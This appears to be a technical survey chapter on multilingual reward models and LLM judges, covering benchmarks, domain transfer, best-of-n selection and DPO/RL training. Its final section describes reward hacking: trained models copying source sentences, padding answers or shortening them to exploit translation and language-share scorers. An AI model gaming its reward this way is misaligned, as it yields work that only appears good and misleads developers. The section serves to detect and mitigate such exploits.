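The researchers also altered answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. One change replaced the answer's central cultural fact, which should affect the score. Other, superficial changes reworded the answer, removed the name of the culture or switched the language. The best models' scores changed most when the fact was replaced, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial changes.

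These questions belong to CARB, a larger test with 8,576 items on cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. A model must pick the correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model, the open Qwen3 235B, averaged 76.5%, and most of the top ten models did worst in Arabic. But each culture has its own questions, which may differ in difficulty, so GPT-4.1's scores of 85.3% in German and 71.5% in English are weak evidence that it judges German better.

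CARB predicted a reward model's usefulness for cultural tasks much better than M-RewardBench did. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of a language model by reinforcement learning, then tested the copies on cultural knowledge and behaviour. Accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, and accuracy on M-RewardBench for less than 10%. A translated general benchmark such as M-RewardBench is therefore a poor guide for developers whose products deal with local customs or values.

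Training on cultural data helped considerably. RM-R1 7B, a judge trained by reinforcement learning, scored 54.6 on CARB. When the researchers retrained it on their mixture of general and cultural preferences, it scored 75.5. Their training method, which also rewards the judge for writing useful criteria before its verdict, reached 78.8 with the same data and a base model of the same size. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the data, but part of that data was the researchers' own and may resemble the test.

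### Deciding whether a language needs its own data

A developer can settle the question with a few days of testing, before paying for translation or annotation:

1. **Check the base model.** Ask it to answer about 20 ordinary prompts in the language and have a native speaker read the results. If most of them are ungrammatical or confused, look for a stronger or specialised base model before collecting preference data.
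2. **Compare with English.** Run the current reward model on about 300 English pairs and on translations of the same pairs. Suppose it is right only in English on 45 pairs and only in the new language on 20. The loss is 25 / 300, or 8.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3, so it is probably real. Poor translation can also cause such a loss, so a native speaker should read some of the 45.
3. **Test on native pairs.** Use about 300 pairs that native speakers have labelled, including local topics if users will ask about them. A result between 44 and 56% can't be told apart from guessing.
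4. **Mix the languages.** If the reward model will compare answers in different languages, score good and bad answers in both. A bad English answer shouldn't beat a good one in the user's language.

If the reward model's accuracy on the native pairs is close to the rate at which speakers agree with each other, the language doesn't need its own training data. The native pairs are still worth keeping because the developer has to repeat the test whenever the base model changes.

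If the reward model is clearly better than chance in a language but much less accurate than in English, training on data in that language is worth trying. A scalar reward model can use translated pairs alongside the English ones, while a judge should preferably be trained on native items. If the model does well in general but fails on local subjects, more translated English pairs are unlikely to help, and the developer needs pairs about those subjects from people who know them.

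If a reward model's accuracy in a new language is near chance, the developer should first try a different base model. If none is available, the developer can translate the answers into English and score the translations, though this hides errors in grammar and tone. If neither option works and there are about 1,000 labelled answers, RELIC is another option. Until the model scores well above chance on answer pairs originally written in the language, people should make the important decisions.

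Before adopting new data, the developer should train two versions of the reward model for the same number of steps, one with the data and one without. If the version with the data trained for longer, a gain from the extra training could look like a gain from the data. The developer should adopt the data only if the version trained with it is better on native pairs in the new language and loses no more accuracy in the existing languages than is acceptable for the product.

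## How far the training carries over to new tasks and domains

A reward model that works well in a language can still fail to score a new kind of answer in that language. Zubiaga and colleagues found that their fine-tuned judges nearly matched much larger models on RECON, the in-domain test, but fell far behind them on FLASK, which has human scores for answers from ordinary language models.

### The same judges on RECON and FLASK

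The first table gives each judge's correlation with the gold scores on RECON, with the mean squared error in brackets. The fine-tuned judges were trained on English, Spanish and Basque together, and the untouched ones had no training as judges. The study counts Command A, a Cohere model, as proprietary.

| Judge on RECON | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.836 (0.72) | 0.816 (0.82) | 0.805 (0.89) |
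| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.741 (1.10) | 0.757 (1.04) | 0.732 (1.14) |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.831 (0.72) | 0.816 (0.80) | 0.828 (0.75) |
| Latxa 70B, untouched | 0.803 (0.87) | 0.705 (1.24) | 0.750 (1.06) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untouched | 0.812 (0.79) | 0.735 (1.07) | 0.734 (1.10) |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.826 (0.74) | 0.766 (0.96) | 0.588 (1.72) |
| M-Prometheus | 0.829 (0.70) | 0.784 (0.84) | 0.689 (1.41) |
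| GPT-5.2 | 0.844 (0.65) | 0.818 (0.77) | 0.700 (0.90) |
| Command A | 0.777 (0.91) | 0.703 (1.26) | 0.662 (1.44) |

Besides leading GPT-5.2 in Basque, the fine-tuned Latxa 8B is level with it in English and Spanish. On FLASK, the picture is very different:

| Judge on FLASK | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untouched | 0.301 (3.16) | 0.193 (2.94) | 0.213 (3.35) |
| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.393 (3.84) | 0.258 (4.18) | 0.308 (3.04) |
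| Latxa 70B, untouched | 0.594 (1.48) | 0.476 (1.66) | 0.424 (2.50) |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.440 (3.02) | 0.350 (2.68) | 0.336 (2.08) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untouched | 0.531 (2.04) | 0.450 (2.18) | 0.417 (2.07) |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.477 (1.94) | 0.413 (2.11) | 0.318 (3.08) |
| M-Prometheus | 0.339 (3.52) | 0.356 (3.38) | 0.227 (4.40) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.684 (1.37) | 0.577 (1.42) | 0.606 (1.53) |
| Command A | 0.570 (1.89) | 0.424 (2.40) | 0.436 (2.07) |

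GPT-5.2 now leads clearly in all three languages. The open-weight Llama 70B, without fine-tuning, beats the fine-tuned Latxa 8B by at least 0.1 in each.

Fine-tuning raised Latxa 8B's correlation on FLASK, but it also raised the model's squared error in English and Spanish. The Spanish error was 4.18, which is worse than giving every answer a 3. Human scores range from 1 to 5, so a constant 3 is never off by more than 2 and its squared error can't exceed 4.

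For Latxa 70B, fine-tuning lowered the correlation in all three languages. This is the only large model that Zubiaga and colleagues tested on FLASK both before and after fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence that fine-tuning harms large judges in general. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because another table in the study lists correlations of 0.524, 0.421 and 0.372 for the model before fine-tuning, which would reduce the losses to 0.08, 0.07 and 0.04.

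### What a high RECON score measures

GPT-4 wrote the training answers to earn particular scores, and GPT-4o later did the same for RECON. A judge trained on 100,000 such items may have learned to recognise an answer written to earn a 2, which is easier than finding the faults in an answer meant to be good.

Results for the other judges in the comparison support this explanation. Prometheus, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus were all trained on the same English collection. In English, their correlations are 0.35 to 0.55 lower on FLASK than on RECON. For GPT-5.2, Command A and the off-the-shelf 70B models, the difference is only 0.16 to 0.28. FLASK therefore seems harder for every judge, perhaps partly because human raters disagree, but correlations drop much more for judges trained on this kind of data.

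RECON still measures some real ability, since Llama 70B reaches 0.81 in English without this training. But the same score is weaker evidence of that ability for a judge trained on similar items.

FLASK differs from RECON in its rubrics as well as its human scores. Its rubrics describe general skills such as factuality, while each RECON item has its own. Zubiaga and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar rubrics.

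Training with English rubrics worked best on RECON but caused larger errors on FLASK, where these judges gave more extreme scores than judges trained on fully translated data. When both were tested with English rubrics, the judges trained with English rubrics had a squared error of 4.42, compared with 2.96 for those trained on translated data, although their correlations were similar.

A developer can correct part of this by fitting a line from the judge's scores to a sample of human scores. The best line leaves a squared error of v × (1 − r²), where v is the variance of the human scores and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, v is 2. The English error of the fine-tuned Latxa 70B would then fall from 3.02 to 2 × (1 − 0.44²) = 1.61. The model without fine-tuning would reach a lower error, 1.29, because fine-tuning reduced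 the correlation and fitting a line can't restore it.

The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the skill. Latxa 70B got slightly better at scoring conciseness, readability and insightfulness, but worse at scoring most other skills, especially logical correctness and factuality. It also got worse at scoring harmlessness and "metacognition", which covers whether an answer acknowledges the limits of the model's knowledge. Zubiaga and colleagues point to earlier findings that fine-tuning can make models hallucinate more and behave less safely. Those findings are about the text models generate, so they may not explain changes in how models judge.

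M-Prometheus shows a similar weakness in reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that the 14B judge was 2 to 8 points less accurate than its base model on MM-Eval's maths items in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Bengali. The seven results are probably not independent, because the maths questions come from a translated set. Even so, a developer who needs to judge answers that depend on facts or calculations should not assume that this kind of training helps.

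### Literary translation and mixed languages

Training on model-written examples can carry over to human judgements when the examples match the task. For M-Prometheus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2,000 English texts for each of eight target languages. It then wrote five translations of each text, one for each score from 1 to 5.

The test, LitEval, uses translations of book excerpts that students had rated. Each judge scored the translations without seeing a reference translation, and Kendall's tau measures how closely its ranking matched the human one. The middle rows of the table show how the result changed as Qwen2.5 7B received more training data.

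| Judge | Average | German to English | English to German | English to Chinese | German to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.394 | 0.268 | 0.490 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untouched | 0.177 | 0.126 | 0.329 | 0.180 | 0.074 |
| With English judging data | 0.284 | 0.207 | 0.285 | 0.318 | 0.324 |
| With English and translation scoring | 0.422 | 0.254 | 0.397 | 0.479 | 0.559 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.532 | 0.466 | 0.543 |

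M-Prometheus 7B beat GPT-4o on average and in three of the four language pairs, losing only from German to English. Its largest lead was from German to Chinese, a pair missing from its training data. That data had translations into German and Chinese but none into English, so the ability to judge text in those two languages may be what carried over, though this is a guess based on only four pairs.

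Adding machine-translated general judging data to the English data lowered the average from 0.284 to 0.222, while native judging data in five languages raised it to 0.337.

The benefit of translation scoring for detecting stray words varied by language and model. On average across Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese, the untouched 7B model chose the clean answer in 54% of these pairs, and the judge trained on English data did so in 66%. Adding translation scoring raised this to 74%, with the largest gain in Basque, from 50% to 75%.

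The finished M-Prometheus 7B reached only 61%, although its training data included the same translation items. The native judging data seems to have undone the gain from those items. At 14B, the finished judge scored 78%, compared with 73% for its base model, so the larger model may have more capacity for both tasks. A developer who needs one particular ability should test the finished model for that ability, even if an earlier experiment showed that the data helps.

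### Knowledge, mathematics and safety

*mR3* tested its judges on three further tasks: INCLUDE for knowledge, MGSM for school mathematics in 11 languages, and RTP-LX for recognising toxic text in 27 languages. The RTP-LX score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts the judge flags). The table shows scores before and after training.

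| Model | INCLUDE | MGSM | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 61.5 → 63.0 | 90.3 → 91.2 | 84.1 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6 → 67.7 | 92.5 → 93.2 | 78.4 → 90.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.7 → 70.6 | 93.5 → 94.0 | 78.4 → 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.9 → 63.7 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 91.3 → 90.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 71.7 | 94.7 | 91.3 |

Training improved every Qwen3 model on all three tests, but the best judge stayed about a point behind its teacher. Most gains in knowledge and mathematics were about one point, except those of the older Qwen2.5.

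The large safety gain may come from a change in how strictly Qwen3 14B judges toxicity. Before training, it scored lower than Qwen3 4B and 13 points below Qwen2.5 14B. It is unlikely to understand toxic text so much worse than those models, but it may have applied a different threshold from the test's annotators. A hypothetical judge shows how a change in threshold could produce a gain of this size. If it flags 65% of toxic texts with 98% precision, its F1 is 2 × 0.98 × 0.65 / (0.98 + 0.65), or 78%. If it flags 86% with 95% precision, its F1 rises to 90%.

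The English-trained R3 8B had already reached 87.1, so about three quarters of the 8B model's safety gain was possible without multilingual training. Qwen2.5, which started high, lost a point.

These results show that training can carry over to new datasets, but they provide little evidence about new tasks, because the mR3 training data already covered knowledge, mathematics and especially safety. The mR3 paper describes RTP-LX as out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source than the safety training data, but judging safety is still a task the model was trained on. Including maths items in the training data may also be why mR3 avoided the loss in reasoning seen in M-Prometheus.

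### Training a reward model to ignore the domain

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled text from a new domain but no preferences. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a way to use such text, called DIAL. It trains a scalar reward model on labelled pairs from one domain while making text from the other domain look similar to the model. With English pairs and unlabelled Korean text, it works as follows:

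1. The base model turns each English and Korean text into an internal vector.
2. A small network, the critic, assigns a number to each vector. It learns to make the average for English as different as possible from the average for Korean. A penalty on steep changes stops it from inflating the gap without limit.
3. Training adjusts the base model to shrink the gap that the critic found, so that the two sets of vectors overlap.
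4. The scoring layer and base model also learn from the English pairs through the usual preference loss.
5. After training, the developer discards the critic and uses the scoring layer on Korean answers.

The gap in step 2 estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Wu and Choudhury show that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one plus (K / 2) × this distance between the domains, where K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change as the text changes.

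This guarantee assumes that the same preferences apply in both domains. Overlap alone doesn't ensure that good Korean answers end up near good English ones. In Wu and Choudhury's example, a model that has learned to pick out the one vegetable in a list of fruit may only have learned to avoid fruit. That rule fails on a list of vegetables with one fruit, and making the two kinds of list look alike won't necessarily correct it.

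The cross-language tests of DIAL used questions from three Reddit forums, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. NLLB translated the data into Korean, Thai and Chinese, and the model trained was Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Each test had 1,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Forum | Language | English pairs | DIAL | Translated pairs | English and translated pairs |
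|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Korean | 60 | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| | Thai | 63 | 66 | 66 | 72 |
| | Chinese | 61 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| Science questions | Korean | 57 | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| | Thai | 62 | 68 | 67 | 67 |
| | Chinese | 59 | 62 | 62 | 64 |
| Simple explanations | Korean | 65 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| | Thai | 63 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| | Chinese | 68 | 67 | 68 | 69 |

DIAL raised the average from 62.0% to 66.1%, about the same as training on translated pairs with their labels. Training the model on the English preferences and to predict more text in the target language gave 61.7%, so the gain did not come from extra exposure to the language.

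However, a developer who has translated the pairs already has their labels, so they can train on the English and translated pairs together. This is simpler than DIAL and reached 67.9%. DIAL would be more useful for unlabeled native text, but this experiment used translations. The texts in both languages also came from the same forums, which probably made them easier to match.

Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL across domains within English. When they trained on formally rewritten Reddit posts and tested on the originals, DIAL raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%, compared with 72.7% for training on labelled originals. The results were weaker when they trained on short fragments of student arguments and tested on whole essays. DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.516 to 0.577, but simpler methods reached 0.567, and training on labelled essays gave 0.857. DIAL appears to help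 when the wording changes, but it is a poor substitute for labels when the task itself changes.

### Checking a new domain before relying on the model

The usual benchmarks can miss a failure in a new domain. M-Prometheus 14B scored well above chance on M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, but *mR3* reports that it scored only 48.2% on IndoPref, the test of Indonesian preferences. That is no better than guessing, while its base model scored 70.0%. M-RewardBench also includes Indonesian, so the language alone probably isn't the cause. The prompt or answer format may be responsible, but the judge would do no better in a product that used the same format.

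For a judge that gives scores, a developer can start with three checks that need little or no human scoring:

- **Compare the score distributions.** Run the fine-tuned judge and its untouched base model on a few hundred answers from the new domain. If the fine-tuned judge gives far more 1s and 5s, read a sample of those answers before going further.
- **Change the rubric.** Score the same answers for readability and then for factual accuracy. A fluent answer with false claims should get different scores. If the two sets of scores are almost identical, the judge is probably ignoring the rubric.
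- **Plant errors.** Change a number, a name or a step of reasoning in about 50 good answers, and have someone confirm that each change makes the answer wrong. The score for accuracy should fall.

The decisive check is to compare the fine-tuned judge's scores with human scores on real answers from the new domain, not on answers written to deserve a particular score. The developer also tests the judge's untouched base model and the largest affordable open model on the same answers. A correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.10 with 200 answers and about 0.07 with 500. Samples this small will reveal a collapse like M-Prometheus's on FLASK, but not a loss of a few hundredths.

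Tests of scalar reward models need pairs of answers instead of scores, with results broken down by the kind of fault in the worse answer. A model that recognises rude or incomplete answers but misses false ones may be suitable for a chat product, though not for medical or legal advice.

If the base model does better, the developer can use it in that domain or retrain with examples of the new task, as Pombal and colleagues did for translation. After retraining, the final test should use answers from a different source than those examples, or it will have the same weakness as RECON.

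## Using the model to select answers and train other models

A reward model with high benchmark accuracy may still not be useful in practice. Most benchmark pairs have one clearly better answer, but developers use reward models to rank answers that one language model wrote to the same prompt, which are often similar. If a developer trains a language model on the scores, that model can also learn to write answers unlike any in the benchmark.

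### Choosing the best of several answers

For the best-of-30 test, Pombal and colleagues used 500 prompts translated from English into French, Chinese and Hindi. Qwen2.5 3B wrote the answers, and the judge scored each one separately. The highest-scoring answer replaced Qwen's default answer, with ties broken at random. The last column gives the selected answers' win rates over the default answers.

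| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untouched | 66.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 68.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untouched | 78.0 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| Hercule | 65.1 | 49.2 | 64.9 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 77.5 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untouched | 80.8 | 68.2 | 54.6 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5 | 77.3 | 64.4 |

Qwen2.5 14B has the best M-RewardBench score in the table but is among the worst at picking answers. Hercule scores at chance level on MM-Eval but picks better answers than M-Prometheus 14B. The two larger M-Prometheus judges differ too little to rank, but the larger one has no advantage here.

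The answer format probably explains part of this, as with Hercule's low MM-Eval score, because only the selection test uses scores from 1 to 5. If an untouched model gives 20 of the 30 answers a 5, its choice among those 20 is random. A developer can reduce ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 then gives 4.4.

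The improvement is less certain than the percentages make it look, because the researchers calculated the win rates from the judgments of another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which compared the answers with those of Qwen2.5 72B. If Llama and the selecting judge both favor longer answers, for example, choosing longer answers could raise the win rate without improving quality. The researchers did not test GPT-4o on this task, so the study doesn't show whether a proprietary judge would have chosen better.

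Suppose that, among answers to one prompt, the reward model's scores and the true quality both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of r. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers then raises the expected quality by r × m standard deviations, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Answers per prompt | m | Gain with r = 0.3 | Gain with r = 0.5 |
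|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 1.02 |

Generating 30 answers instead of 8 takes almost four times as much computation but raises the gain by less than half. Improving the reward model helps more. Eight answers with r = 0.5 give a larger gain than 30 with r = 0.3, where r is the correlation between the model's scores and answer quality within a prompt. Under the same assumptions, a model with r = 0.5 ranks two random answers correctly two thirds of the time, so a useful reward model may have unimpressive accuracy on pairs this close in quality.

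### Training a larger model with DPO

*mR3* reports using its 14B judge to supply the preferences for training Qwen3 30B with DPO. The chat prompts came from the Aya dataset and M-RewardBench, and the maths prompts came from another collection. The researchers repeated the training with preferences from NVIDIA's 49B multilingual judge. Win rates are against GPT-4.1 mini on open-ended prompts, and the other rows give accuracy.

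| Test | Before DPO | DPO with mR3 14B | DPO with NVIDIA 49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 23 languages | 39.1 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Win rate, English | 49.1 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Knowledge (INCLUDE) | 65.0 | 68.8 | 66.1 |
| Olympiad maths, 38 languages | 40.2 | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Competition maths, 55 languages | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The smaller judge produced most of the improvement in open-ended answers and did better on knowledge and mathematics, possibly because its training data included both subjects. The 49B judge's lead across 23 languages exceeds the margin of error, which is under one point, but the difference in English is well within it.

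GPT-4.1 mini judged the open-ended answers against its own. Its answer always came first, which probably gave it an advantage, but the same advantage applied against all three versions. The evaluation lacks a comparison with DPO using the original Qwen3 14B as judge. Since mR3's training added less than two points on the multilingual benchmarks, that model might have supplied almost equally good preferences.

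Whitehouse and colleagues also found that their trained judges could improve other models' proficiency across languages.

### Ranking a model's own answers

*CroCo* tests whether a reward model trained only on English preferences is enough to train models in other languages. The method has five steps:

1. Translate 20,000 English prompts into each target language.
2. Let the model that is to be trained write 64 answers to each prompt in each language.
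3. Score them with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model with English preference data and a multilingual base model.
4. Take the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 1.5, that is the answer closest to 1.
5. Train the model with DPO on these pairs.

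The researchers trained models in 11 European languages and tested them in three more. The main experiments used EuroLLM 9B and a 3B Aya model, each trained jointly on seven languages. On tests of knowledge, reading and grammar, the joint training changed EuroLLM's scores by between −1.3 points (Italian) and +1.2 (German), and the Aya model's by at most 0.6. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered both models' scores by about 4 to 11 points.

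The gains were larger on open-ended prompts, but they depended on the judge. The table gives the win rate of each trained model over its original version, adjusted for answer length.

| Language | EuroLLM 9B, Qwen3.6 judge | EuroLLM 9B, Magistral judge | Aya 3B, Qwen3.6 judge | Aya 3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
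| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

For the Aya model, the average is 61% with the Qwen judge and 52% with Magistral, a model from Mistral. The reward model is also built on a Qwen model, so the Qwen judge may share some of its preferences. Magistral is the weaker judge on M-RewardBench, scoring 78.9 to the Qwen judge's 90.8, so it may have missed real improvements. Without human ratings, these results aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

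EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each separately. The jointly trained model gained 0.2 to 0.5 points on the structured tests in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were absent from the DPO data. All 14 languages use Latin script, so the method is untested on languages with other scripts, such as Hindi or Thai.

DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If the model would rarely write either answer, comparing them gives little information about its own mistakes. This is the usual explanation for why answers from other models help less. To test it, the researchers trained EuroLLM on answers from the Aya model. Its average score on the structured tests across the seven languages rose by 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when it learned from its own answers.

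This difference is small, and the source of the answers isn't the only thing that changed, since the Aya model is also smaller and wrote less varied answers. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support because native speakers rated the results. In its Norwegian experiment, training on the model's own answers preserved fluency better than supervised training on translated data, even though the reward model was not fluent in Norwegian.

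Developers may be able to skip translating the prompts. Training EuroLLM on English pairs alone raised its scores in the six other languages by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 when it was trained on pairs in each target language. With Italian excluded, the English pairs did slightly better on average.

### Rewards without a trained multilingual reward model

As noted earlier, a model trained with DPO can also serve as a scalar reward model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, use one trained on English pairs to score answers in other languages. They pair a Spanish answer, for example, with the English prompt and an instruction to answer in Spanish. The score is

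β × ln(probability after English DPO / probability before it) − α × length,

where β and α are constants and the last term penalises long answers. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a preference pair for another round of DPO.

On 100 pairs per language, writing the prompt in English instead of the language of the answer raised the scores' agreement with GPT-4o's choice from 59% to 66%. A 13B reward model trained on multilingual human votes reached 63%, which is too close to 66% to conclude that it did worse.

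Translating the answers into English before scoring them gave only 46 to 48% agreement outside English, and training on these scores made the model worse in every language except English. The 8B model translated the answers itself, so a better translator might change the result. If no reward model covers a language, the translator is worth testing before its translations are scored.

After two rounds with the English prompt, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, averaged over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. In a separate experiment, the unadjusted win rate rose from 4% to 14% in Bengali, from 14% to 30% in Thai and from 3% to 6% in Swahili. Longer answers may account for part of those three gains. The method needs no separate reward model, but it requires the model's weights from before and after DPO.

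For mathematics and other questions with known solutions, a judge can compare answers with an English reference. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a 7B model on translated solutions. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini decides which answer in each pair is closer to the English solution. Each answer's total reward is the share of comparisons it wins plus its rewards for a correct result, the right format and the right language.

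Giving the judge the reference raised its accuracy from 76% to 86% when one answer was entirely correct and the other entirely wrong. Accuracy rose from 47% to 60% when both results were wrong but only one answer had sound reasoning, and fell from 81% to 77% when both results were correct and only the reasoning differed. The effect on the trained model was modest: its average accuracy was 64.6% when the judge had the reference and 63.5% when it didn't, and the reference lowered the score on one of the two tests outside mathematics.

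This method still depends on a proprietary judge. Each prompt's eight answers form 28 pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders, so 500 training steps with 32 prompts each require 896,000 judgements. A small open judge would save money at that volume, but the study didn't test one. *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model* (Faisal, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related reward based on how closely an answer matches the meaning of an English one.

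Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to compare a response with. *Verifying the Subjective* (Sha and Zhu, 2026) replaces the overall score with a checklist. For a letter of condolence, a checklist might ask whether the letter names the person who died, uses a suitable form of address and stays in the requested language. A judge gives a verdict and a justification for each point, and the results become the reward for reinforcement learning.

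Sha and Zhu report substantial improvements across seven kinds of task in 50 low-resource languages, measured on a test suite they built. A checklist makes errors easier to find, because a native speaker can dispute a single item, but it still requires a judge that is proficient in the language.

### When the model learns to exploit the scorer

Reward hacking happens when a model in training gets higher scores by exploiting the scorer's errors. Best-of-n selection carries the least risk because it only chooses among answers from an unchanged model. DPO on a fixed set of pairs can teach the model the scorer's errors, but it can't uncover new ones during training. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers change in response to the scores, so training can uncover a weakness and exploit it thousands of times.

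*Mending the Holes* provides the clearest multilingual example of models learning to exploit a scorer's errors. Some models trained on translation-quality scores learned to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it. One of the scorers, MetricX, gives scores from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). For an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation −2.4 and an English paraphrase −3.1. A Chinese translation with an invented clause scored −2.1.

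GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, can magnify small scoring errors. The model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers score almost the same, that deviation is small, so even a tiny bonus for copied text can push the model strongly towards copying.

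The researchers' solution gives any translation in the wrong language a score of −25. Other translations get the MetricX score plus 20 × F, where F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. If 18 words of a 20-word source match words in a 20-word translation, F is 0.9, which adds 18 points. If the model pads the translation to 30 words, only 60% of its words have a match, so F falls to 0.72 and the bonus falls to 14.4.

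The word-matching score created a new weakness, because words copied from the source match perfectly. The researchers had to add another language check, which finds and masks foreign words within a translation. Developers should look for new ways to exploit the reward after any change to it.

Excess length is another common problem. In the first round of training by Yang and colleagues, leaving out the length penalty made answers 22% longer. This raised the plain win rate from 21.9% to 23.1% but lowered the length-adjusted rate from 16.5% to 14.3%. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* reports that further training on a small set of human translations corrected severe padding in Chinese-to-Thai generation.

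Sutawika and colleagues at first rewarded the share of an answer that was in the target language, and the model learned to write very short answers to reach 100%. They then gave a fixed reward to any answer that was at least 70% in the target language. A scorer that prefers translationese could likewise train a model to write translationese, and a multilingual judge from the same model family might not detect it.

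A rising reward during training is therefore no proof of progress. The following checks are cheap enough to run on every saved checkpoint, using about 200 prompts per language that are not in the training data:

- Score the answers with a judge from a different model family. If the training reward keeps rising while this judge's scores level off or fall, stop and read the answers.
- Track average length, the share of answers in the wrong language and the share of words copied from the prompt. A sudden change in any of them usually has a cause that is visible in a few examples.
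- Give native speakers 100 pairs of answers from before and after training, in random order and without labels. The new answers need to win about 60 of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Developers should check results for each language and task separately. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine base models with rewards for correct answers and found that good averages could hide severe losses. Some models got worse at difficult mathematics or at unfamiliar tasks in English while keeping their ability in the training language. Since losses can occur even when the reward comes from checking the answer, a better reward model won't prevent all of them.

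If the checks show that the language model has learned to exploit the reward model, returning to an earlier checkpoint is usually safer than trying to remove the behavior with more training. The developer can then add examples of the exploit to the reward model's training data as rejected answers. If that is too slow, best-of-n selection with the same reward model still gives some of the benefit of training and leaves the language model unchanged.
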